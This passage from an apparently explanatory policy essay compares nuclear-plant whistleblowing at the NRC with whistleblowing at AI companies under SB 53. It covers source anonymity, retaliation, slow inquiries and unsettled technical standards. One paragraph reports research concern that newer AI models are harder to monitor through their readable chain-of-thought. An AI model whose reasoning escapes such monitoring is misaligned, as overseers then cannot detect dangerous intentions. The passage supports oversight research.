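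The inspectors at Millstone saw the offloads but assumed the licence allowed them, so evaluators would need more than access. They would need to know the company's framework well enough to notice a departure from it, and they would need some independence from the company that admits them. One model is Little Harbor's contract at Millstone, which barred it from doing other work for Northeast. A government could also employ the evaluators itself, as the NRC does with its inspectors, if it could recruit people with the right skills.

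### Small teams, fast releases and unsettled standards

A source at an AI company may be easier to identify than one at a nuclear plant, because only a handful of people may know the result of a particular test, while several shifts at a plant with hundreds of employees may know about the same faulty valve. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who used their anonymous internal channels, especially if they open them only to covered employees, and notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying. A regulator can disguise its questions by asking for many records at once, but it can't hide that a complaint contains something only two people knew. The regulator should explain this risk before the source decides how much to disclose, as NRC inspectors do with allegers.

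A source at an AI company may also have more to lose. Kokotajlo's shares were worth far more than the salary a typical nuclear worker risks. Spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, but SB 53, unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, does not protect a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation. These problems depend on what employment contracts and the law allow, so an intake office can't solve them by handling complaints more carefully.

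The NRC spent 148 days on its Peach Bottom inquiry. AI companies release models so often that an inquiry of that length could end after a newer model had replaced the one in question. The finding could still matter if the company had used the same faulty test on the newer model.

The lack of settled technical standards may be the hardest difference to overcome. Galatis and Northeast disagreed about assumptions, but both could calculate how much heat a reactor core produced and compare the water's temperature with a limit of 150°F. Korbak and colleagues worried that newer AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Part of their concern is about chains of thought, the reasoning some models write before answering, which researchers read for signs of dangerous intentions. There is no accepted standard for how much of a model's reasoning must remain readable, so a review board could agree with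 every fact in a complaint and still not know whether the model was too dangerous to release.

The NRC's standards were not fully settled, since it had approved fuel pools under different criteria over the years, but it could still investigate whether a plant matched its own analysis. An AI office could likewise investigate whether a company had kept its promises. It could refer complaints to outside researchers when they concern dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, but it would have to tell the source plainly that a referral was not a finding that the model was safe.
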